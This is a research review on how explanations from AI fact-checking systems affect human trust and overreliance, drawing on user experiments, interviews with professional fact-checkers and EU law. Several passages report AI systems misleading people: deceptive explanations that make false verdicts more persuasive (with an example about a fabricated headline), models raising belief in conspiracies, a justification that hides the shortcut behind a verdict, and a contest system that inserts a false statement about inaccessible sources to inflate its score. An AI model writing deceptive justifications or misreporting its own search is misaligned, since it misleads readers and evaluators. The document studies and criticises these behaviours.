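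Rarer errors are also harder to study. An auditor who checks 100 verdicts from a system that is right 75% of the time will find about 25 mistakes, enough to notice that many of them involve the word "never". If the system is right 95% of the time, the auditor has to check about 500 verdicts to find as many. A shortcut based on that word does less harm in the more accurate system, but it can go undetected for longer and cause a cluster of errors when the claims change.

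The optimistic case is stronger for a reader with one claim to check, but the opposing case is stronger for someone deciding whether to rely on a system for claims that nobody has checked. For the second person, what developers reward may matter more than model size. Training with Veri-R1 made a small model select evidence more precisely than GPT-4o, and Yu and colleagues made a model of the same size depend more on its reasoning. Developers achieved both results without a larger model, but they had to reward or demonstrate something beyond the right answer.

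A reward for fact-checking could also test whether the verdict depends on the evidence. Deng and colleagues came close to this by training a Llama model to withhold its verdict when the evidence was removed. A developer could go further by reversing the evidence during training and rewarding the model for reversing its verdict. That would penalise answers from memory but could make the model more vulnerable to planted evidence.

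## What experiments show about readers who are given explanations

Training can make a verdict depend more on the evidence, but a reader sees only the verdict, the explanation and sometimes the sources. To find out whether the explanation helps, researchers have tested fact-checking systems on people, mostly members of the public who take paid studies online.

### Trust, reliance and accuracy

Trust is an attitude, which researchers measure with questionnaires. Reliance is behaviour, usually measured as how often a person accepts the system's verdict. Accuracy is how often the person ends up with the right answer. A person can be high on one of these and low on another. For example, they may trust a system but still check its sources, or distrust it but accept its verdicts because checking takes too long.

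Accuracy on its own can hide how people use a system. Suppose a system is right about 80 of 100 claims. Anna accepts every verdict and gets 80 right. Ben accepts 72 of the 80 correct verdicts and rejects 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so he gets 82 right. Their accuracy is nearly the same, but Ben caught ten errors and Anna caught none. The difference shows only in the cases where the system is wrong:

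overreliance = wrong verdicts the person accepts / all wrong verdicts

Anna's overreliance is 100% and Ben's is 50%. Researchers also need to report how many correct verdicts people accept, because someone who rejects every verdict has no overreliance but gets no benefit from the system.

People's opinions of an explanation are a poor substitute for measures of performance. Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues, in *Beyond Transparency*, tested several kinds of explanation on 406 people, including some journalists. The explanations made the system seem clearer and more useful but did not consistently improve performance.

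Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When an AI Says It Is False*, studied trust by having 291 US adults look at headlines in FactDeck, an application that imitates social media posts. FactDeck attributed its fact-checks either to an AI or to people, and supported them with contradicting evidence, with suspicious wording in the post, or with no reasons. According to Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons*, participants preferred some explanation to none. They trusted AI and human fact-checkers about equally, because a belief that machines are objective offset a belief that they lack human judgment.

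Participants understood reasons based on evidence better than reasons based on wording. The system refuted the Harrow Street bridge claim because the claim contained "never", so the faithful explanation would highlight that word. A developer who chose explanations by how well readers understood them would probably cite the engineering log instead.

### Highlights beside headlines

Lim and Perrault (2023), in *XAI in Automated Fact-Checking*, tested explanations on 180 people in the United States. Each person rated 12 political headlines, half of them true, from 1 (false) to 4 (true). Each headline came with a fact-checker's label. A control group of 30 saw only the label. Five other groups of 30 also saw LIME scores, SHAP scores, attention weights, social media comments, or excerpts from news articles.

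Lim and Perrault scored each rating by how close it came to the truth, with 4 as the best score. The SHAP group averaged 3.49 and the control group 3.24. No other group did significantly better than the control group, and no explanation significantly changed people's willingness to share the headlines.

The three word-based displays were mock-ups that gave each word the same importance. Yet the attention group averaged 3.21, significantly less than the SHAP group. SHAP's display used two colours to show whether a word counted for or against the headline, while the attention display used one. Presentation can therefore affect people's judgments even when the underlying model stays the same.

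LIME and SHAP also made people's scores more alike, which Lim and Perrault interpret as a sign of reliance. But they compared people's ratings with the truth, not with the fact-checker's label. The two comparisons agree only when the label is right, so the experiment cannot measure overreliance.

### Faster answers and missed errors

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, separated the cases where the system was right from those where it was wrong. They asked 80 crowdworkers to judge whether 20 claims each were true. Half the claims were true, and all came from a game in which players write claims that are hard to check. The workers were split into five groups of 16, and each group saw different material. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) generated the explanations using ten Wikipedia paragraphs per claim, and its verdicts were right 78% of the time.

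| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's case for each side | 73% | 56% |
| The paragraphs and the explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall, people were 74% accurate with ChatGPT's explanation and 73% accurate with the paragraphs. They took about one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the paragraphs. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people with its explanation did worse than people who had only the claim. They would have scored slightly higher overall, at 78%, by accepting every ChatGPT verdict.

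Which kind of help is better depends on how often the system is right. If c is the share of claims it gets right, the explanation and the paragraphs lead to equal accuracy when

87c + 35(1 − c) = 79c + 54(1 − c)

This gives c ≈ 0.70. If the system were right 95% of the time and people treated it the same way, their accuracy would be 84% with the explanation and 78% with the paragraphs. These figures are rough because each group had 16 people, but they show how an explanation can raise average accuracy while leaving most of the system's errors undetected.

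When people overcame a wrong explanation, the most common reason, in 41% of cases, was that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT rejected the claim that Charles Evans Hughes, a former Chief Justice of the United States, died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but then said that he died in Massachusetts and was buried in a New York cemetery. A model that writes more coherently would give readers fewer such clues.

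### Making the case for both sides

Si and colleagues tried to reduce overreliance with contrastive explanations, which argue both that the claim is true and that it is false. These raised readers' accuracy from 35% to 56% when ChatGPT's ordinary explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when that explanation was right. At these rates, contrastive explanations would be better overall only for a system that is right less than 60% of the time.

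The drop occurred partly because ChatGPT could argue convincingly for the wrong side. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in career wins. The refuting text correctly put him fifth, but the supporting text said he was third, and some people believed it. About 42% of the reasons people gave for their answers were about which side sounded stronger. In another 27%, both texts supported the same answer, although Si and colleagues had asked ChatGPT for opposing texts.

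The experiment does not isolate the effect of reading both sides, because this group also did not get a single verdict from ChatGPT. Some people may have done better on the claims ChatGPT got wrong simply because they had no verdict to copy.

Adding the ten paragraphs to the ordinary explanation helped less. Accuracy on ChatGPT's errors rose from 35% to 43%, a difference that could be due to chance, although the paper's introduction describes the reduction in overreliance as significant. Readers given both also took the longest, at 2.7 minutes per claim.

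### Persuasive reasons for false verdicts

Matthew DeVerna and colleagues found related harms in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024). Discernment is how much more people believe true headlines than false ones. ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false political headlines in the experiment but was unsure about most of the true ones. Its fact-checks did not significantly improve readers' discernment, whereas fact-checks written by people did.

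ChatGPT's fact-checks made people less likely to believe true headlines that it mislabelled as false, and more likely to believe false headlines when its verdict was uncertain. Perhaps people expected an AI to reject false headlines, and took an uncertain verdict as a sign that the headline might be true. Abstaining may therefore reduce a system's errors but still influence what readers believe.

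Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) studied wrong verdicts in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*. Their 1,192 participants each rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), received feedback from an AI, and could then change their ratings. On average, half of the feedback was wrong. Some participants were told only "This is true" or "This is false", while others also got an explanation.

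Wrong verdicts increased belief in false headlines, and reduced belief in true ones, more when they came with explanations. These deceptive explanations were also more persuasive than honest ones. Scoring well on a test of reflective thinking did not reliably protect people from them. Explanations were less convincing when their reasons did not support the verdict.

One false headline was that Planned Parenthood, a US provider of abortions and other health care, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza" for 2 April. The deceptive explanation called the headline true and described a nationwide bus tour to publicise an abortion campaign. Even if the tour existed, it would not show that the organisation had announced the event.

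Danry and colleagues picked the best explanations for their experiment from a larger set, so a typical wrong explanation from an ordinary system may be less persuasive. They also seem to have mislabelled at least one trivia item. Their published examples label "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. If this item was in the experiment, some people who seemed to be deceived were accepting a fact. The mistake does not affect the results for news headlines.

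An automated fact-checker can produce such text even if its developer is honest. Danry and colleagues generated their explanations by having GPT-3, an early large language model, complete sentences such as "This is TRUE because...". A system that reaches a wrong verdict and then writes a justification for it does much the same.

Research on conversations with AI also suggests that persuasiveness is not a reliable sign of truth. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in 2024 that dialogues with a language model durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues reported that models can also increase such belief. A conversation gives a model more chances to persuade than a single paragraph does, but in either case a change in readers' beliefs does not show that the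 explanation was good.

### Evidence beside the explanation

Warren and colleagues studied what happens when readers can easily check the evidence. They recruited 208 native English speakers from six countries and gave each person eight claims, with up to five minutes per claim. The claims covered subjects such as gun laws, the calories in a scone and the woodland of Northern Ireland. Everyone saw the verdict, a certainty score and two boxes they could open to see the evidence.

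One group of 70 also saw explanations of the system's uncertainty, produced with CLUE. Another 69 saw explanations of the verdict, and the remaining 69 saw only a sentence restating the verdict and its certainty. For each of the eight verdicts, four of which were wrong, participants chose to use the AI's prediction or to do more research.

| | Uncertainty explanation | Verdict explanation | No explanation |
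|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct verdicts | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Accepted wrong verdicts | 32% | 39% | 36% |
| Opened all the evidence | 55% | 57% | 83% |
| Reported using the evidence | 65% | 71% | 68% |
| Reported using the explanation | 59% | 61% | 34% |

Across all groups, people accepted 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. The differences between the groups in the first two rows were not statistically significant. However, the experiment had too few participants to reliably detect smaller than medium-sized effects, so it does not rule out a small increase in overreliance from the verdict explanations.

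People reported using the evidence for 68% of decisions, the explanation for 52% and the certainty score for 31%. Only three of the 208 people never opened any evidence. People with a written explanation opened less of the evidence, so the explanation partly replaced it. People accepted 50% of verdicts when they reported using the evidence and 64% when they did not. These figures combine right and wrong verdicts, so they show more caution but not necessarily better judgment.

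People's opinions were again a poor guide to how useful an explanation is. Participants rated the usefulness of the verdict explanations at 5.1 out of 7 on average, and they gave the restatement 4.7, although it added no information to what was on the screen.

The certainty score also influenced participants, who accepted 63% of the verdicts with a certainty above 50% and 47% of the others. The experiment was designed so that half the verdicts were wrong at either level, which made the score useless for spotting errors, but participants had no way of knowing this.

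#### A contradiction in the trust results

Participants also answered ten questions about their trust in the system, scored from 10 to 50 in total. Across all 208 participants, those with more trust accepted more verdicts (correlation 0.43), but within each of the three groups the correlation was negative (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35).

Such a reversal can happen when the groups have very different averages, for example if one group both trusts the system far more and accepts far more verdicts. Here, average trust was similar across the groups (33.4, 33.9 and 32.0), as was the share of verdicts they accepted (52%, 58% and 54%). The overall correlation should therefore be close to those within the groups, so at least some of these figures must be wrong.

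The published version, which Sun reprints, keeps all four correlations and renames trust "subjective reliance". Until someone corrects the correlations, the experiment cannot show whether people who trusted the system accepted more of its verdicts. The paper also reports that people with more trust used the evidence less, but this result depends on the same trust scores.

#### Limits of the experiment

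The biggest gap is that every group had the evidence. Warren and colleagues plausibly suggest that access to the evidence kept the explanations from causing overreliance, but testing this would require a group given explanations without evidence.

The choice participants face also affects the results. In a trial run with five people, Warren and colleagues asked whether each claim was true. Participants read the evidence and largely ignored the AI, so the researchers instead asked whether they would use the AI's prediction. This made participants consider the system, but it also gave them the safe option of choosing "do more research". Choosing it when the AI's verdict is wrong counts as avoiding overreliance, whether the person spotted the error or was just unsure.

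Warren and colleagues gave the explanations a standard opening, made their structure and length more consistent, and added missing links to the evidence or the certainty score. Unedited explanations might be harder to follow and contain other clues that something is wrong.

Participants also did not know who had published the evidence. The instructions were to assume it was reasonably reliable, but some participants judged it by its style or by whether it contained statistics. On the open web, these readers might find a false report convincing because it contains many invented statistics.

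### A second AI's opinion

A March 2026 experiment by Irons, Cooper and colleagues had a less reassuring result about explanations. Its 162 participants checked facts, such as where a study took place, that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles on threatened animals. The researchers had replaced about 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones. Of the three groups of 54 people, one could read the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw only an explanation written by a language model.

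| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but they conceal a large difference in overreliance. Let w be the share of wrong answers that people accepted. With 30% of answers wrong, the other figures determine w:

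acceptance − accuracy = 0.3 × (2w − 1)

For the explanation group, 0.865 − 0.808 = 0.057, so w is about 0.60. The same calculation gives 0.26 for the full article and 0.19 for the three paragraphs. People who saw the explanation therefore accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as either other group. People who saw the paragraphs rejected more of the correct answers, but this drawback was smaller.

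Acceptance rose most for answers that required a list or a summary, which are harder to check. Across all participants, trust in the AI's answers correlated with acceptance (0.57). The explanation affected people's trust in the AI whose answers it supported, but people given the explanation did not trust it more than other groups trusted the article or the paragraphs.

Part of this reliance was reasonable given what participants had been told. Irons and colleagues said that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it judged the answer correct or incorrect, and most people would give some weight to an independent check. In fact, the model was prompted to justify the answer, so its explanations were closer to advocacy, although they sometimes included objections to wrong answers.

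### Why the results differ

The table below compares how often people accepted the system's answers in three of the experiments. The Wikipedia claims come from Si and colleagues, the news and health claims from Warren and colleagues, and the animal articles from Irons and colleagues. For the Wikipedia claims, accepting an answer means giving the same verdict as ChatGPT.

| Material and help | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Share of answers that were wrong |
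|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims, explanation only | 87% | 65% | 22% |
| Wikipedia claims, explanation and ten paragraphs | 87% | 57% | 22% |
| News and health claims, verdict explanation and two passages | 76% | 39% | 50% |
| News and health claims, two passages only | 73% | 36% | 50% |
| Animal articles, explanation only | about 98% | about 60% | 30% |
| Animal articles, three paragraphs only | about 84% | about 19% | 30% |

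Overreliance was highest when people had an explanation but no evidence, which supports Warren and colleagues' view that access to evidence matters. How much work it takes to use the evidence may matter too. The ten Wikipedia paragraphs came to nearly 1,900 words per claim and lacked some of the necessary evidence for almost a fifth of the claims. Warren and colleagues' participants had two short extracts on the same screen, and the explanations they were given referred to particular phrases. Warren and colleagues report that when earlier studies offered links to outside pages instead, only 10 to 28% of people clicked them.

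The option to do more research probably also lowered acceptance in Warren and colleagues' experiment. Participants in the Wikipedia experiment had to answer true or false, even if they had doubts. The gap between 65% and 39% therefore overstates how much better Warren and colleagues' participants were at spotting errors.

A high error rate may also have made people more careful. Half of Warren and colleagues' verdicts were wrong, and a person who read the evidence could notice this after a few claims. Most systems in use are right more often, so their users have less reason to stay alert. But the error rate cannot explain the results for the animal articles, because all groups saw the same share of wrong answers and those given only an explanation still accepted far more of the wrong answers.

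No experiment has yet separated these influences. Researchers could do so by giving each participant an explanation, short evidence, both or neither, and repeating the test with systems that are wrong 5%, 20% and 50% of the time. Participants should be able to answer "true", "false" or "unsure", so that caution does not count as detecting an error. The results so far support showing short extracts and their sources next to the verdict rather than an explanation alone.

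The experiments also do not show whether a faithful explanation helps readers more than an unfaithful one. Lim and Perrault drew their highlights by hand, Danry and colleagues and Irons and colleagues had models generate justifications for answers chosen in advance, and Warren and colleagues edited what their model wrote. In the closest test, researchers predicted ProoFVer's verdicts more accurately from its proofs than from the retrieved sentences, but the test did not measure overreliance.

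An experiment could directly test whether faithful explanations help readers by using a system with a known shortcut, such as the one that refutes claims containing "never". Half the readers would see that word highlighted, and the other half would see a justification that cites the engineering log. All of them would then decide whether to accept the system's verdicts on new claims. If faithfulness helps, the readers who saw the highlight should accept fewer wrong verdicts on true claims that contain "never", even if the other group found its explanation more convincing.

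## What professional fact-checkers need from an explanation

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public who had to decide whether to accept a verdict. A professional fact-checker also has to publish the verdict and defend it. *Show Me the Work* (Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, 2025) reports on mid-2024 interviews with ten professional fact-checkers from eight countries, including Poland, Nigeria, India and Argentina. They had 2 to 12 years of experience, and each described how they had checked a recent claim.

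### What they ask of a tool at each stage

Six of the ten fact-checkers used software to find claims worth checking, and they wanted little explanation of it because a poor suggestion wastes only a moment of their time. One Nigerian journalist had worked out that a tool tended to flag sentences with figures or words such as "highest" and "lowest". Relying on such cues is a shortcut, but it is harmless when a person makes the final choice of what to check.

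The fact-checkers were more demanding about evidence. They look for primary sources, such as court documents, official statistics and original recordings, and some avoid news articles because these add interpretation. They check whether a dataset covers the right period and whether anyone has criticised its methods, and they call experts when the records are inconclusive. They want a tool to show what it searched for, which sources it checked, and why it treated a source as relevant and credible. Both passages about the windmill claim would disappoint them, since each reports another fact-checker's conclusion. They would want the text that the meme quoted and energy figures for real turbines.

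Several of the fact-checkers interviewed struggled to explain how they reach a verdict, and some described an instinct that comes with experience. Colleagues then test that judgment, and at one Polish organisation the whole team must agree before an article is published. The interviewees wanted a tool to show the exact material behind its verdict, such as the seconds of a video that show signs of manipulation. Seven also wanted to know what data the tool was trained on, partly because many tools work poorly outside English or with African accents.

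Certainty scores helped some fact-checkers, but others could not interpret them. One asked what the difference between 65 and 74 meant. Another said a bare percentage would make him more sceptical, but he would welcome a reason, such as that a key report came from a scientist with many retracted papers.

### An account that someone else can repeat

Nine of the ten fact-checkers raised replicability, meaning that someone else can follow the published steps and reach the same result. One described telling readers which website to open, what to search for and which page to turn to. Some avoided paid tools so that readers could repeat the check for free. Warren and colleagues conclude that an automated explanation should show the steps that led to the verdict, cite specific evidence, and state what is uncertain or missing.

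The main kinds of explanation each supply only part of this:

| Explanation | Specific evidence | Path to the verdict | Gaps and uncertainty | Enough to repeat the check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights | Mark words or passages | No | No | No |
| Prose justification | Only if it cites passages | Gives one, perhaps not the model's | Only if the text mentions them | Only if it lists searches and sources |
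| Inspectable steps | Proofs quote it, but arguments from memory do not | Show how the steps lead to the verdict | Can show which step lacks support | The final calculation, but not the search |
| Certainty figure | No | No | A number without a reason | No |

CLUE gives reasons for the certainty figure, but it traces doubt to pairs of phrases, while the fact-checkers wanted to know about weak or missing sources. The last column is the easiest to improve because software can record every query and page the system opened, so nobody has to rely on the model's own description of its search.

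An explanation can be replicable but unfaithful, meaning that readers can repeat the check but aren't told how the verdict was actually reached. The fact-checkers acknowledged that their articles make the research look orderly when it was often chaotic. This does little harm, because readers can repeat the check without knowing what first convinced the author. Likewise, a system could publish the search that found the Harrow Street bridge's engineering log, and readers could confirm the closure without learning that the system had based its verdict on the word "never".

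The interviewees disagreed about how much it matters that an explanation reflects the tool's inner workings. Three would accept one that did not, provided their readers could understand it. Another worried that a tool might be "hallucinating the methodology". Ten interviewees are too few to show how common either view is. What fact-checkers say they want may also differ from what would help them.

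### Journalists who used a system

Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, measured performance as well as opinions. They had 27 journalists and 406 crowdworkers judge eight news items before and after seeing a truthfulness rating, supposedly from an AI. The researchers had prepared the ratings themselves and made two of the eight wrong. One group saw only the rating, another also saw highlights and a readability score, and a third saw the rating with a written explanation. People wrote these explanations, which therefore show what a very good system might produce.

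With the AI's help, the crowdworkers' accuracy rose from 73% to 82%, but the journalists' rose only from 88% to 89%. The journalists still rated the versions with explanations as more useful, and in the final questionnaire they reported trusting them more. They were less likely than the crowdworkers to follow the two wrong ratings.

The experiment is weak evidence that explanations cannot help experts. Each version had only eight to ten journalists, and they were already more accurate than the AI, which was right 75% of the time. The experiment also does not establish Schmitt and colleagues' suggestion that written explanations bring the public up to expert level. They found no significant difference between journalists and the public when both received written explanations, but that comparison included only ten journalists.

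*Beyond Transparency*, the 2025 paper by Schmitt and colleagues, appears to analyse the same experiment, since the recruitment numbers and several test statistics are identical. It adds participants' answers to open questions, but it does not independently confirm the earlier result. About 69% of the answers on how people judge an article mentioned the reputation or credibility of its source. Of those who saw only the rating, 20% asked how the AI had reached it, compared with 10% of those who saw highlights and 8% of those who saw written explanations. An explanation can therefore satisfy people's curiosity about the system, whether or not it is faithful.

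### Journalists who rated a system

Altoe, Pinto and Pinto, in *Explainable Automatic Fact-Checking for Journalists Augmentation in the Wild* (2025), built a system with many steps that a journalist can inspect:

1. A language model writes ten yes-or-no questions about the claim, five on the assumption that it is true and five on the assumption that it is false.
2. The system searches the web for each question, and a model answers "yes", "no" or "unverified" from summaries of the results.
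3. A small classifier receives only the number of each answer in the two sets, six numbers in all, and predicts one of six verdicts.
4. A language model writes an article to explain that verdict.

The answers to the ten questions influence the verdict, but the classifier receives only their totals, not what the questions were about. The article comes after the verdict, so it cannot influence the verdict.

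In one study, 103 journalists recruited online, 93% of whom had fact-checking experience, read a description of the process and rated its output for five claims. Average scores ranged from about 3.4 to 3.9 out of 5, and 93% of participants rated the process's trustworthiness as adequate or better. They rated the system's summary as more credible and rigorous than a human fact-checker's in 60% of the ratings, and equally so in another 21%.

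These ratings do not show that the summaries were correct. Raters judged the system's summary at least as credible as the human one in 81% of ratings, but factually aligned with it in only 67%. If both questions covered the same summaries, at least 14% of the ratings were of a summary that raters found at least as credible as the human one but not factually aligned with it.

The journalists also did not check any claims with the system, so the study did not measure accuracy or overreliance. In a separate test, the system's verdict was within one step of PolitiFact's on the six-level scale 80% of the time. If all six ratings were equally common, always answering "half-true" would score 50% on this measure. About one in five of the system's verdicts was off by at least two steps, and a useful explanation would help a journalist notice those errors. Altoe and colleagues do not report whether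 explanations of wrong verdicts received lower ratings. In comments, some journalists asked for clear rules on how the system selects sources and handles bias, much as the ten interviewees had.

### Drafting the whole article

The four experts interviewed for *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?* (Sahnan et al., 2025) expected a published fact-check to give reasons for its verdict, explain where the claim came from, cover the claim's likely interpretations, and link to public sources. One expert had seen language models invent arguments and web addresses to fit a verdict.

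The QRAFT system takes a claim, its verdict and the evidence, and divides the writing among three language-model agents. A planner extracts relevant facts and makes an outline, a writer drafts the article, and an editor asks the writer ten questions about unclear passages and proposes changes. Editing runs for up to five rounds.

Fact-checkers then rated articles on 12 climate claims without knowing who or what had written them. For comparison, a language model had scored articles from a larger test set. The scores are out of 5:

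| | Single prompt to GPT-4o mini | QRAFT | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation of evidence, rated by a language model | 4.11 | 4.56 | not rated |
| Presentation of evidence, rated by fact-checkers | 3.62 | 3.45 | 4.79 |
| Fit to publish, rated by fact-checkers | 3.16 | 3.25 | 4.83 |

The language model rated QRAFT's presentation of evidence above the single prompt's, but the fact-checkers slightly preferred the single prompt's. QRAFT cited over 90% of the supplied sources, compared with about 30% for the single prompt, but the fact-checkers complained about details that did not help settle the claim. One article gave the carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels without explaining how they related to the claim that atmospheric carbon dioxide is natural. The fact-checkers said a complete draft saved them little time because they would have to verify every argument. They preferred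 a tool they could steer while it worked.

QRAFT used GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so a current model would probably write better articles, but newer work does not yet show that professionals would publish them. The new article-writing contest in *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* uses automatic scores instead of expert ratings. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* describes the system that came third of nine, with an average score of 0.428 against 0.272 for the organisers' baseline. About nine tenths of that lead came from covering more of the supplied sources.

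Part of that coverage was artificial. The system discarded documents that were empty or had little similarity to the claim, then added a sentence stating that these sources "were consulted but could not be accessed". This is false for readable documents discarded for low similarity. The sentence raises the score but misinforms readers about the search, which is the part of the process that fact-checkers most want to repeat.

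Hasan, Anik and colleagues (2026) took one of the experts' worries more seriously in *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026*, instructing their system to report any conflict between the evidence and the supplied verdict instead of arguing it away. However, if a sentence lacks a citation, their software looks for a supporting passage and cites it. This helps a reader check the sentence, but the system may not have used that passage to write it.

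### Reasons required by European law

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a platform to give a user a clear and specific statement of reasons when it removes their post, shows it to fewer people or otherwise restricts it for being illegal or breaking the platform's rules. The statement must include the facts the platform relied on, the law or rule it applied, any use of automated means and the ways to appeal. A fluent justification could supply the facts about the claim, but the platform would have to add the rest. The Act does not require an account of the network's calculations. But if a system flagged a post because of the word "never" and the statement cited only the engineering log, the user would be disputing facts that had not driven the decision, and the platform would arguably have failed to give the facts it relied on.

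The EU's AI Act mainly requires these systems to disclose that AI was involved. Its transparency rules in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, as the law firm COBALT notes, and the Slovenian regulator AKOS gives 2 December 2026 as the deadline for older systems to mark generated text. A publisher must also disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. These duties concern the text's origin, so a fluent or even faithful justification does not meet them. Stricter duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027. The Act's list of high-risk areas includes employment, education, credit and law enforcement, but not fact-checking, although Schmitt and colleagues classify fact-checking tools as high-risk. Most of these tools therefore probably have no duty under the AI Act to explain their verdicts.
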